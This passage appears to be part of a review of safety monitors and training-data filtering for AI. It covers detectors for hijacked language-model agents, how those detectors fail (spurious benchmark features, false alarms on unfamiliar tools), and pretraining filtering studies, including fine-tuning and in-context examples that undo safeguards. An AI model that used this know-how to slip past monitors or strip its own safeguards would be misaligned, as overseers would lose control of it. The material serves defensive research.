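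T3 is fast enough for this role. Checking the output about every 20 tokens added between 1.5% and 6% to the time a small language model took to generate text. That experiment measured only speed, and the accuracy tests above used complete texts, so neither shows how well T3 judges half-finished answers.

### Guards that judge a whole run

Judging an agent's actions is harder than judging a prompt, because the danger of an action often depends on earlier steps, as in the office agent's leak.

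In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore trained guards on complete runs labelled safe or unsafe. They searched research papers and security reports for new threats, turned those threats into tasks, and recorded an agent attempting them. They then used the guards' errors on a separate set of runs to choose further tasks. This is nearly the opposite of T3's approach, because it keeps adding unsafe examples.

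The guards were tested on AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by agents that use computers. When GPT-5.5 controlled the agent, an ordinary Llama Guard 3 model recognised 3.6% of the unsafe runs, while a Llama Guard model of the same size recognised 92.8% after the new training. Average accuracy was 38.8% for seven existing guards and 82.4% for the three newly trained ones.

These scores also imply a high false-alarm rate. They are consistent with a test set in which about three quarters of the runs were unsafe and the newly trained Llama guard flagged about 47% of the safe ones. The safe runs presumably came from tasks meant to provoke harm, so ordinary office work might cause fewer false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions an earlier detector with the same problem, which was also trained on labelled runs and flagged 66.7% of harmless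 data.

### Detectors trained on harmless runs

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea behind T3 to agents. Its detector turns each run into a graph whose points are steps, such as tool calls and messages, and whose links show which step supplied information or work to another. One network summarises what happened in the steps, and another summarises how they are connected. Together they produce a vector z for the whole run.

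The researchers represent normal behaviour by several typical vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, since a research task and a debate between agents can both be harmless but look very different. The score is the squared distance to the nearest of these:

score = min over k of ‖z − cₖ‖²

They set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of the harmless training runs exceeds it. They report that the detector caught most attacks and failures on three benchmarks, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. If one run in 10,000 were an attack, a detector that caught every attack with a false-alarm rate of 1% would still be wrong in about 99% of its flags.

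To train the networks, Zhang and colleagues altered harmless runs to create artificial bad ones. Known types of attack and failure break certain patterns, such as agents keeping to their assigned roles, so the researchers chose alterations that break those patterns too. The training therefore draws on the researchers' knowledge of attacks, even though it includes no recorded ones.

Few other recent detectors for agents are trained only on safe examples. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) aims to block actions that don't fit known legitimate runs, but it also uses runs labelled as malicious. *TrajAD* (2026) trains on both normal and faulty runs. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that standard methods for finding anomalies without labels missed differences in meaning between agents' plans. Its own detector reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic benchmarks. F1 combines the share of unusual runs caught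 with the share of flags that are correct.

### New tools and new benchmarks

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of such detectors, including Skynet's. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test runs, far more than most services would expect. Abbasi et al. also point out that Skynet's harmless and harmful test runs came from different sources, which raises the same doubt about style as the tests of T3.

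They then ran their own experiments with detectors trained on labelled attacks. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its flags would be correct. This figure would rise to 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary ones, and fall to 3.9% if they were all designed to be hard to classify. A single false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless runs were used to measure it.

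Unfamiliar tools also caused false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from a detector that reads the sequence of tool calls, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some of the names at random during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%, although the detector still became worse at ranking runs. This is the language-agent version of the robot that meets a cup of a new colour. The result shows that training can make a detector less sensitive to one kind of harmless novelty if the developer knows which kind to expect.

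The clearest evidence about style came from moving detectors between two benchmarks. Detectors trained on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic runs, performed at about chance on recorded runs from AgentDojo, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. The same types of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 on new AgentDojo tasks when trained on AgentDojo. Some detectors had apparently learned how each benchmark's creators produced the data. In AgentDrift, for example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training runs and in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones.

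These detectors' training data included attacks, so the experiment doesn't directly test safe-only training. But a detector trained only on harmless runs could rely on the same accidental features and treat a missing date as a sign of danger. Prompt filters have a similar problem. Abbasi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fomin in which the usual way of testing classifiers of malicious prompts overstated their AUROC on a new data set by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

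One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer to AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. It prompts a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. Its AUROC was 0.93 with either of two models, though Meta had already evaluated its instructions on AgentDojo. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that this question is closer to what matters than the surface features of a run. AlignmentCheck still produced many false alarms. With Llama 3.3 70B, it caught 90% of hijacked runs in AgentDojo but also flagged 17% of harmless ones, so if 2% of runs were attacks, fewer than 10% of its flags would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, that share rose to 32% on AgentDojo but was only 5.4% on AgentDrift.

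## Models whose entire training data were filtered for safety

The encoders in the T3 filter had presumably learned from both harmful and harmless text. Several groups have instead removed harmful material from the data before training. Filtering can change what a model produces, what it knows and what it can recognise as harmful, but not always all three together. For example, a model that has seen few insults may write fewer of them but also be worse at detecting them.

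### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both effects in language models with 1.5 billion parameters. They used the Perspective API to give every document in two public text collections, C4 and the Pile, a toxicity score from 0 to 1. They then trained models on versions that left out all documents above a certain score. To measure output, they gave the models prompts designed to elicit toxic text. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on new ones. The table shows the average percentage changes compared with training on the whole collection:

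| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, the least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| C4, scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| C4, scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| C4, scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| The Pile, scores above 0.3 | 60% | −31.1% | −2.7% |

Training on C4 with the strictest filter halved the model's toxic output but also made it worse at recognising toxic text. Recognition fell most on DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples, where the score on the last and hardest round dropped from 84.2 to 75.6. On Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the score dropped only from 91.1 to 90.2.

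The loss in recognition probably came at least partly from the missing toxic text, not just from having less text. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the data, but when Longpre and colleagues removed 54% of C4 for low quality instead, recognition rose by 1.8%.

Every model in this comparison was fine-tuned on labelled toxic examples, so the experiment measured how well a filtered model learns to recognise toxicity from labels. This is easier than recognising toxicity after training only on safe text.

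### Adding text from 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained language models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive discussions. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. Because every model was trained on the same amount of C4, a loss of clean text could not explain any difference between them.

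They expected the extra text to give the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A network often represents a concept as a direction in its vectors. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so pushing the vectors along one of them also disturbs other concepts. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

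where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. In a toy Transformer with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, at least one concept must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. Concepts that were rare in the training data began with higher entanglement than the others, and this fell as their share of the data grew.

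To test the larger models, the researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each attention head to tell toxic texts from harmless ones, using 8,960 human-labelled examples. Average probe accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained without any. The gain was small, but more heads also had very accurate probes. In another test, the researchers looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to a probe's toxic direction. About 11 were toxic in the model trained with 4chan text, compared with about 6 in the other.

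The accurate heads matter for steering, which shifts the outputs of selected heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The next table compares a model trained without 4chan text with one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
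|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic without steering, but much less toxic with it. The comparison is fairest under weak steering, when the two models' losses are almost equal. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions more than the other model's. Toxicity under steering began to rise again when more than 10% of the training data was 4chan text.

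Including 4chan text reduced toxicity after the models were trained to favour the better of two answers, as well as with steering. After this training, toxicity was 38.9 without 4chan text and 27.5 with 10%. The evidence that 4chan text helps against deliberate attacks is weaker. An automated search for prompts that elicit harmful answers succeeded on 92 of 200 requests against the steered clean model and on 77 against the steered 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

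The 4chan posts were not labelled as harmful during pretraining, and labels came only later, with the probes. The theorems on negative examples concern learners that receive labels, but here even unlabelled bad examples made the concept of toxicity easier to find once a few thousand labels were available. The clean model also had some concept of toxicity, since strong steering halved its toxic output. That concept may have come from toxic text left in C4, which is only nearly clean.

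### An image model trained without unsafe images

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of filtering in image generation. The model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. A Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters computes each step, guided by vectors from a separate text encoder whose weights stay fixed.

The researchers began with 7.94 million images that other AI systems had generated. LlavaGuard, a model that classifies images by safety, flagged 1.2% of them for content such as nudity, violence or weapons. The researchers trained one model on the whole collection and one without the flagged images. For two others, they repeated flagged images until these made up 5% or 9.6% of the data. Each model then produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. LlavaGuard flagged the following shares:

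| Unsafe share of training images | All prompts | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Filtering reduced unsafe output without making the pictures measurably worse, but most of the unsafe output remained. The training data made no clear difference on ordinary prompts, so a developer who tested only those would miss both the benefit of filtering and the remaining danger.

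The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of one million instead of 7.94 million, the rate of unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Training for longer on a fixed mixture had almost no effect. With 0.6% unsafe images, doubling the number of training steps doubled how often the model processed each unsafe image but raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

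### Where the remaining unsafe images come from

Friedrich and colleagues argue that the model combines parts of safe images into unsafe ones. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, kitchen knives and spilled red paint from separate safe pictures might be able to draw a stabbing. LlavaGuard's results give this explanation some support. It had passed every image in the 0% training set but flagged one in six of the resulting model's outputs, so the flagged pictures can hardly be plain copies of training images.

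Another possible explanation is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe training images. The researchers ran three other safety classifiers on the 0% collection, and 1.0% of the images were flagged by at least two of them. The researchers call this far too little to explain the result, but small amounts can matter, since training data with 1.2% flagged images had raised unsafe output by four points. Retraining gave stronger evidence against this explanation. The researchers discarded every image that any of the four classifiers had flagged, about 15% of the collection, and a new model trained on the rest still had an unsafe output rate of 13.6%.

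Even the drop from 16.6% to 13.6% is uncertain. Five training runs on the 0% collection had average rates between 14.5% and 19.3%, although a later pair of runs agreed closely. The rate also depends on the classifier, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers for the same pictures from the 0% model.

AI-generated training images do not explain the result either, because a model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs and other real web images produced unsafe output more often (23.1%).

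The text encoder is harder to rule out. Replacing it with another common encoder, CLIP, lowered the rate of the 0% model to 14.7%. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe concepts, the rate was 9.6%, so the encoder has considerable influence. The researchers then removed a single direction that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones in the original encoder's vectors. The rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. This rules out one simple channel, but the encoder could still pass on unsafe concepts through many directions at once.

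Distorted pictures may also account for some of the flags. A quarter of the way through training, when the 0% model's pictures were still poor, its rate was 33.5%, about twice the final rate. But distortion alone would presumably also trigger flags on ordinary prompts, and the finished model had almost no flags on those prompts.

The argument for composition therefore depends on ruling out other explanations, and the paper does not trace any unsafe picture back to the safe images that supplied its parts. Composition is still the most plausible explanation for much of the remaining output, because generative models combine familiar parts well in other experiments.

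### Fine-tuning on safe images

The benefit of filtering shrank when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe output from the 0% model rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, while unsafe output from the other models trained on about eight million images rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. The 0% model was still the safest, but by a smaller margin.

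The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the model better at drawing realistic pictures of whatever the prompt requested, including unsafe things. If so, the filtered model was safe partly because it lacked skill, and further training on safe images can give it that skill. This is a problem for any safety argument that considers only whether each training example is safe.

### Removing facts

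Filtering has worked better for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models that lacked knowledge of biology that could be used in weapons. They used a public set of multiple-choice questions as a harmless stand-in for this knowledge. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical terms. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and kept those that seemed harmless.

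The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. On questions that are hard to guess from the wording of the answers, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and a model with the milder filter scored 33.9%, where chance is 25%. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering reduced general knowledge very little. On a broad test of 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 45.7% and the one with the milder filter scored 44.7%.

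O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed. The knowledge remained hard to restore even after 10,000 steps and up to 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

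The filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. They did well on questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models' weights but left their reading ability intact, so a search tool could supply the missing facts. Circuit breaking helped against this attack, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

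The models were not trained to refuse requests, so the experiment does not measure whether they could recognise a dangerous question. Recognition might even be harder for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, just as someone who knows no chemistry may not notice that two household products are dangerous to mix.

### Facts and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering removes knowledge better than it removes tendencies, such as writing toxic text or attempting to comply with harmful requests. They argue that specialised facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a model is unlikely to reconstruct them from the rest of the data. Tendencies don't depend on precise information. For example, an insult requires only common words and a hostile tone, both of which remain in ordinary text.

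One study tested two chat models from another group, one of which had been trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other to fine-tuning that taught it to comply with harmful requests. It was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of other harmful requests with compliant answers. In-context learning may explain this, since the examples in the prompt supply the pattern that the filter removed.

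These chat models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and they differed from the biology models in both their training and what the filter removed. The comparison therefore supports the proposal but does not isolate the cause of the difference. Filtering can also reduce tendencies, as Longpre and colleagues used it to halve toxic output from models trained on C4.

The image experiments fit the proposal fairly well. As the unsafe share of the training images grew from 0% to 9.6%, the share of outputs with nudity rose from 2.7% to 5.1%. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend. A model has to learn what a naked body looks like, but it may be able to build a humiliating scene entirely from ordinary people and objects. However, weapons added less than one percentage point to unsafe output even though they made up 37.5% of the original unsafe images, perhaps because a model can already learn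 to draw a knife from the many safe pictures that include one.

### Rewriting harmful text

The two chat models came from *Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the information in harmful text while changing how a model learns it. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using classifiers trained on GPT-4's judgments. A language model then rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. One page showed an old postcard of a lynching. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it.

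The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They also turned these conversations into short articles, which they call moral education, on the ethics of the behaviour.

They compared several pretraining mixtures. Every model afterwards received the same instruction training, which included examples of refusals, and then practised school mathematics. Instruction training alone reduced successful attacks to nearly zero for the models they tested at that stage. The mathematics practice undid much of this, and the differences between mixtures then became visible:

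| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues explain that a model never exposed to unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. But keeping only these pages also removes facts and variety, so the lack of harmful content may not be the only cause.

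The best result came from marking harmful text with a special token during pretraining. While the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by this token. Harmful requests succeeded only 8.4% of the time with this method, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the token only during fine-tuning. The search procedure works as a monitor inside the model, but it depends on training with labelled harmful text.

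The rewritten pages and refusals are safe to read, but they aren't strictly safe-only data either, because they give the model negative examples. A refusal states a harmful request and marks it as unacceptable, and an article on ethics identifies which actions are wrong. Their success and the result for the safest pages are therefore both evidence for telling a model about danger rather than leaving it out of the training data.

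### When to introduce the rewritten text

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when models began to receive the rewritten text and refusals. The models trained on 600 billion tokens. Three of them began to receive this material at the start, after 20% of training and after 60%, respectively. The second and third saw only safe text until then, and a fourth saw only safe text throughout.

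Before any instruction training, the safe-only model was the least safe under ordinary sampling, and the models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest. Those two also resisted automated attacks better than the safe-only model and the model that started at 0%. After training on mathematics, though, starting at 0% or 20% worked best, and starting at 0% worked best with the search procedure that uses warning tokens. The right timing therefore depends on how developers will later train and run the model.

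Safe-only training also reduced the model's knowledge. The safe-only model answered 6.0% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 12.7% for the model that received rewritten text from the start. The two models' averages over seven ability tests were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%.

Sam and colleagues also measured recognition by training probes on the models' internal vectors to separate safe web pages from harmful ones. The earlier the rewritten text entered training, the more cleanly the probes separated the two. This agrees with the 4chan experiment, although the rewritten text described harm rather than being harmful itself. In both experiments, the probes learned from labelled unsafe text.

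### A monitor trained entirely on safe data

None of these six studies tested a monitor with every component trained only on safe data. The classifiers and probes that measured recognition all used labels for harmful text, and the studies of image output and biological knowledge did not test recognition in the filtered models. Seo and colleagues' simulated car had an alarm trained only on safe data, but the only danger was leaving a field, which is far simpler than the dangers a language model has to judge.

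A test with language could start with the safe-only model of Sam and colleagues. An engineer could use it to turn texts into vectors, apply T3's measurements to those vectors, and set the threshold using only safe texts. Comparing this monitor with a second one, identical except that its language model was trained on unfiltered text, would show how much recognition depends on earlier exposure to harmful text. The harmful and harmless test texts would have to match in topic and style to avoid the doubts about T3's own tests.

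Somebody would also have to decide which training texts were safe. The filters in these studies were trained on judgments of harmful examples made by people or models: the Perspective API on annotated comments, the biology classifier on documents labelled by experts, and the web-page classifiers on GPT-4's scores. A model trained on the filtered text receives no unsafe examples, but judgments about such examples still helped determine which texts it received. A collection might be safe for some other reason, as with the records of a machine that has never had an accident, but most collections of text have no comparable history to show that they are safe.
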